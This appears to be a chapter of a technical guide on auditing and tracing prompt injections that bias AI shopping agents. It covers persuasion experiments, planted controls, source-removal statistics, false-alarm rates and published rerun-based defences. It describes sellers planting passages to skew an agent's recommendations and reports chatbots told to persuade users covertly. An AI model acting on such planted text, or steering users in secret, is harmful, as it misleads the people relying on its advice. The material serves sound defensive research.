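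If an agent buys the product, its choice is final, but if it only recommends one, the user can ignore the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether people follow such advice, with 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books shown as sponsored, so participants choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

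| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed none, even when the chatbot openly promoted certain books.

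Putting the sponsored books first had little effect on how often participants chose them, while persuasive descriptions raised the rate by a further 34 points. An audit that finds only a change in order is therefore weak evidence that users will choose differently, and a change in emphasis may matter more. When chatbots were told to persuade, caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 points more common in their descriptions of books without a sponsor. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when this imbalance was larger. But the use of caveats was left to the models, so the pattern doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices.

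Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar for the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that persuasion had genuinely convinced people. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most participants in every condition gave theirs up for a dollar, so many of the choices can't have meant much to them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

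These experiments show that slanted advice can change what people choose. They don't show that a planted passage would have as large an effect, because the chatbot's operator had told it to persuade throughout the conversation, and a passage on one page among many influences the answer much less. E-books are also cheap, and people may examine advice about a laptop or a pension more carefully.

An invented example shows how a large change in recommendations can become a smaller change in sales. Suppose a passage raises a brand's chance of being ranked first from 20% to 40%. If 30% of users buy the brand when it is first and 10% buy it otherwise, purchases rise from

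$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 14\%$$

to

$$0.4 \times 30\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 18\%$$

The 20-point shift in ranking produces a 4-point shift in purchases. This calculation does not account for any change in wording. To account for it, the evaluator can show people saved answers from the two versions at random, ask them to make a choice with something at stake, and tell them afterwards what the study was about.

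### Planted controls

An audit that finds no shift is informative only if it could have detected one. Evaluators can test this by adding an effect of known size, called a planted control. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
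| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit could reliably detect disparities of 0.25 or more, but the largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid benchmark was 0.067 places. A planted control should be about as large as the smallest effect that matters, because detecting a large effect is weak evidence that the audit would detect a small one.

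An evaluator can test an audit by adding a control, an effect whose size is known or estimated beforehand, to the recorded results or to the pages the agent reads. To add one to the results, the evaluator uses a program to change the outcome in a known share of the injected runs, then checks that the analysis reports the right difference. This tests the statistics but would miss a fault that kept the injected text from reaching the model. To add one to the pages, the evaluator makes a change that should affect any sensible agent, such as a price cut. If separate runs have shown that a 10% discount raises a brand's inclusion rate by 15 points, the audit should find roughly the same rise. This tests every step from the page to the final count, though the expected rise is itself an estimate.

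Planted controls don't catch every fault. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, a reworded instruction appeared to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. The schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. An injection audit could make the same mistake in a subgroup where the injected and comparison runs come from different scenarios.

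### What a null result supports

A credible report should let readers check each step from the audit to ordinary use. Besides the effect and its interval, it should include:

- where the scenarios came from, and which real requests they leave out;
- the model version, settings and interface;
- how often the agent called the scenarios tests, compared with genuine requests;
- the results of a placebo contrast and a planted control of a relevant size;
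- a check that the versions have the same mix of scenarios and document positions in every subgroup;
- how often live searches return the kind of page that carried the passage.

With these in place, a null result can support a claim that the effect is smaller than a stated size under the tested conditions. Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more rankings of individual candidates in hiring, and an equivalence test then limited any penalty for Black applicants to 0.052 places, below the published 0.067. They could not exclude a penalty of 0.067 places in lending or triage. Their result applies to rankings that allow ties, but the reversal might still appear when a model has to put identical candidates in order.

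In the book experiment, the "Sponsored" labels and warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Readers could easily read too much into this null result. The published standard errors imply a rough 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have been nearly useless or may have prevented a substantial part of the effect.

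A well-supported null result might show that one wording of a planted passage changed a brand's inclusion rate by less than 5 percentage points across 100 shopping scenarios with one version of an agent. A company could reasonably use that result to decide whether the passage needs an urgent response. But the company could not conclude that the agent resists injection in general, because a seller whose first wording fails can try another.

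## Tracing a shift to an unknown source

Measuring the effect of a planted passage is easier than finding one. In the audits described so far, the evaluator wrote the passage, knew where it was and could run the agent with and without it. A company that wonders why its shopping assistant keeps recommending a little-known brand has none of these advantages. The assistant may have read 20 pages, any of which could contain an injection, though most likely none does.

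The company has to make many comparisons instead of one, and most will involve pages that did not cause the shift. A result that would be convincing in a test of a planted passage can therefore be weak evidence that a particular page caused the shift.

### Removing one source at a time

The basic method is source removal:

1. Save every page the agent read, and run the agent many times on the full set.
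2. Replace one page with a fixed page on an unrelated product, and run the agent the same number of times.
3. Put the page back, and do the same with each of the other pages.
4. Compare the recommendations from each reduced set with those from the full set, looking for changes in either direction.
5. Read the pages whose removal changed the recommendations, and judge whether any of them contains an injection.

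With 20 pages there are 21 arms, one for the full set and one for each page removed. At 100 runs per arm, a single scenario takes 2,100 runs and has about 80% power to detect a page that raises a brand's inclusion rate from 30% to 50%. If the page raises the rate only to 40%, the evaluator needs about 356 runs per arm for the same power, or nearly 7,500 in total.

All 20 comparisons use the same full-set runs. If the brand happens to do well in those runs, removing almost any page will seem to hurt it. It is therefore worth giving the full set a larger share of the runs. Running the full set about 380 times and each reduced set 86 times keeps the total number of runs the same and lowers the standard error of each comparison by about 16%.

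A genuine page can also shift an agent's recommendations. Replacing a single genuine review in Paeng's earbud study roughly halved how often Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the brand, so source removal would have flagged that review. The evaluator then has to apply the rule, written in advance, about which sources may settle which questions. Replacing one paragraph at a time with neutral text helps show which part of the page causes the shift. If the effect comes from a table of battery measurements, the page is probably just informative.

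Even a page with a well-established effect may not have caused a particular answer. If a brand appears in 50% of runs with the page and 30% without it, then at least 20 of every 50 answers that include the brand when the page is present would have left it out otherwise. The chance that the page caused any one of those answers to include the brand is therefore at least 40%, but it could be higher, and we can't tell by how much from the runs.

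### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1% of sources contain an injection, and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Among 1,000 sources, the test flags 8 of the 10 injected ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 14% of its alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of injected sources, $P$ the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi P}{\pi P + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

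A stricter test with 60% power and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 6 injected sources and about 1 clean one, so about 86% of its alarms are right. Detecting a 20-point shift with this test takes about 150 runs per arm instead of about 95. The evaluator can instead repeat the looser test, with new runs, on the 58 or so sources it flagged. It would flag about 6 injected sources and 2 or 3 clean ones both times, so 72% of the final alarms would be right.

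These figures depend heavily on the 1% rate. *Supplement to "Reasonable Doubt"* (Kline and Walters, 2021) shows that as offenders become rarer, the share of accusations that are false under an ordinary significance test approaches 100%. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in every million. At that rate, even the stricter test would be right in only about one alarm in 200. The true rate may be higher, especially on product pages, but removing sources still makes most sense where there is already some reason for suspicion.

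The calculations also assume that clean pages don't influence the recommendation. If a tenth of them contained honest evidence that moved it as much as an injection does, the stricter test would flag 59 of those 99 pages, along with 6 injected pages and 1 flagged by chance. Only 9% of the flagged pages would then contain an injection. More runs would not help, because they would also flag more of the pages with honest evidence, so someone has to read the flagged pages.

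### From a labour market to one employer

Regulators face a similar problem with hiring discrimination. A correspondence study may show that employers on average favour white names, but a regulator has to decide which employers to investigate, often based on four applications to each. Kline and Walters treat such a study as a collection of thousands of small experiments. Four applications are weak evidence about one employer, but the whole collection shows how common each pattern of callbacks is, and this "indirect evidence" helps to interpret each employer's pattern.

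Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an earlier version of the work, give an example from the résumé study by Bertrand and Mullainathan. An employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white applicants. An employer who ignored names and called back two applicants would choose that pair one time in six. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers who called back two applicants were not discriminating. Of all the employers with two callbacks, 34% called only the white applicants. Bayes' rule then gives

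$$P(\text{not discriminating}) \le \frac{\frac{1}{6} \times 0.56}{0.34} \approx 0.27$$

Discrimination is common among employers with two callbacks, so this employer is probably discriminating, even though chance would produce the same pattern one time in six, too often to pass an ordinary significance test. When only 1% of sources contain an injection, that low rate is evidence against an injection in any one source, so even a result that passes the test may be a false alarm.

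The answer also depends on the statistical model. In a later experiment with 2,305 job listings, Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the employers with this callback pattern were discriminating. A simpler model of the same data, in which employers either discriminate heavily or not at all, gave an estimate of 62%, which is below that minimum.

Under the simpler model, about 17% of employers discriminate. Suppose a regulator investigates only employers who are at least 80% likely to be discriminating. With four applications per employer, this rule would flag almost nobody. A significance test at the 1% level would flag more employers, but most of them would be innocent. With ten applications per employer, Kline and Walters found that the regulator could detect 7% to 10% of the discriminating employers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Close to nine in ten flagged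 employers would then be discriminating.

An evaluator with a large archive of sources, but only a few runs for each, could use the same approach. But Kline and Walters count any difference in an employer's callback rates for the two groups as discrimination, whereas a page can change a recommendation for good reasons. The evaluator could therefore learn from the archive how many sources affect recommendations, but not how many contain injections. The evaluator could estimate that by reading a random sample of the flagged pages and counting those that contain injections.

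### False discovery rates and decoys

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses p-values to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms. Kline and Walters prove that a probability threshold can limit it too. If a regulator investigates only cases with more than an 80% probability of guilt, and those probabilities are correct, at most 20% of the investigations will be mistaken on average.

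Decoys give another way to estimate the share of false alarms. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use them to test explanations of a language model's errors, for example that it fails more often on long inputs. To make a decoy of this explanation, they shuffle the labels that mark which inputs are long, so any remaining difference in error rates is due to chance. They then count how many decoys look as striking as the real explanations.

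For a source audit, the evaluator can pool the runs with and without a page, then deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes. This needs no new runs. If there are $L$ sources and $K$ decoys, and $R(\tau)$ sources and $D(\tau)$ decoys show an effect of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false alarms at that threshold is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

Suppose there are 20 sources and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 14 points, 5 sources and 9 decoys pass, so the estimate is (20/200) × 9/5 = 18%. At 18 points, 4 sources and 2 decoys pass, and the estimate falls to 5%. An evaluator who accepts at most 10% would use the higher threshold.

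The estimate can be too optimistic, particularly with few decoys. If no decoy passes, the estimate is zero, even though a larger set might have included one that did. In simulations with 41 candidate explanations, 100 decoys and no real patterns, the method by Repantis and colleagues selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg. A second check on fresh examples reduced these rates to 8.5% and 1.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the decoy method's rate after the second check fell to 3.7%. The decoy method also had little power with such small samples (115 to 160 examples), confirming a real difference of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations.

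Benjamini-Hochberg is therefore the better default for an audit with ordinary p-values. Harmless pages may be more useful decoys than shuffled runs, even though each page needs its own arm of runs. The evaluator adds a few to the set and removes them one at a time, like the other pages. Unlike shuffled runs, which show only the effect of chance, harmless pages also show whether swapping a page in itself disturbs the ranking.

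### Two sources that push the same way

Removing one source at a time can miss an injection if another page has the same effect. Suppose pages A and B each raise a brand's inclusion rate from 30% to 50% on their own, and the two together also raise it to 50%. If the evaluator removes either page alone, the rate stays at 50%, and it falls to 30% only when both are removed.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a planted instruction and a legitimate article both lead a model to give the same release date for a television series. Removing either text alone barely changes the probability of that answer, so neither seems to affect it.

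Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with facts that appear several times in a long document. They gave four models six pages each and covered up the passage that a benchmark listed as the source of the answer. Between 76% and 94% of correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy of the fact, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, removing one passage would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Each model's result is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in all four.

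One remedy is to remove sources in groups. Testing every pair among 20 pages would take 190 extra arms, or 19,000 runs at 100 per arm, so the evaluator needs a reason to group particular pages, such as a shared owner, praise for the same brand or the same unusual claim. Yuan and colleagues automated the search for repeated claims by having a model state the fact in one passage, look for other passages that might contain it and check each candidate. Covering the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every known copy.

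This would work less well for pages that promote a brand in different ways, for example if one praises its sound and another misstates a rival's battery life. Removing a group also removes honest evidence, so the evaluator should compare the result with what happens when random groups of the same size are removed. And if removing A and B together changes the recommendation, the evaluator still can't tell which one the agent relied on.

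Adding pages one at a time to a set of neutral ones reveals overlapping causes that removal misses, but not pages that work only in combination, which removal finds. The table shows the measured effect of page A in each case, assuming only pages A and B matter.

| How A and B affect the brand | Remove A from the full set | Add A to neutral pages | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one raises the rate from 30% to 50% | 0 | 20 | 10 |
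| Only both together raise it from 30% to 50% | 20 | 0 | 10 |

With two pages, the last column is the Shapley value, which averages a page's effect over every order in which the evaluator could add the pages. Calculating it exactly for 20 pages would involve more than a million sets of pages. The evaluator can approximate it by including each page in each run with a probability of one half, then estimating every page's effect from all the runs together. With 2,100 runs, each page would be present in about 1,050, and the standard error would be about 2 points, compared with 7 points for removing one page at a time with the same number of runs. A's 10-point average effect would then be easy to detect in either row of the table. However, the agent reads only about half of the real pages in each run, and a page may matter more or less in the full set.

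TracLLM uses a faster search for long contexts. It splits the texts into groups, scores each group's contribution to the answer, discards the lower-scoring half and splits the rest again until single texts remain. In one test it found 89% of the malicious texts that a known attack had added to a question-answering dataset. But it returns a fixed number of texts whether or not any are malicious, so it suits investigating an answer already known to be wrong. *AttnTrace* (2025) also reports that TracLLM is slow, taking hundreds of seconds per answer.

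A model's training can be another overlapping source, and the evaluator can't remove it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage reveals where a claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removal scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, partly because a model could often produce the same claim from memory. If removing a passage has little effect on a model's recommendation of a famous brand of earbuds, that may therefore mean only that the model would have recommended them anyway.

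### Defences that rerun the agent

Several defences published in 2026 remove parts of an agent's input or rerun the agent during a task. CausalArmor (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) acts when an agent proposes a sensitive tool call, such as sending a message. A smaller model estimates how much less likely the call would be without the user's request and, separately, without each tool result. If a tool result contributes more than the request does, CausalArmor cleans that result, deletes the reasoning that followed it and has the agent choose again.

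AttriGuard (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call by replaying the step from a shared history, with the tool results rewritten by a model to sound less like instructions. The call goes ahead only if the agent proposes an equivalent one in the replay. AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restores a saved state each time a tool returns content, then reruns the step with the original content and with a cleaned version. If the pending action seems to depend on the suspect text, the agent continues from the cleaned version.

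The base rate of attacks matters here too. In tests with GPT-4o by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, CausalArmor intervened in 57.7% of harmless tasks, AttriGuard in 25.8% and their own AgentSentry in 2.1%. If 1% of tasks contained an attack and AgentSentry caught all of them, about a third of its interventions would be in tasks with an attack. False alarms do less harm in this setting than in an investigation of a suspect page, because the agent can carry on with the task. The agent completed 76.3% of harmless tasks with AgentSentry and 78.4% without any defence.

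All three systems judge tool calls. He and colleagues exclude attacks that achieve their aim through text alone, such as a biased review of a research paper, and a reordered list of earbuds is the same kind of case. One rerun can provide useful evidence about a tool call, because an equivalent call either appears again or does not. A ranked list often changes between runs even when nothing is wrong, so one rerun provides very little evidence. AttriGuard roughly doubles an agent's token use, but checking one recommendation against 20 pages would take about 2,100 runs, which is feasible in a later investigation but not while a user is waiting.
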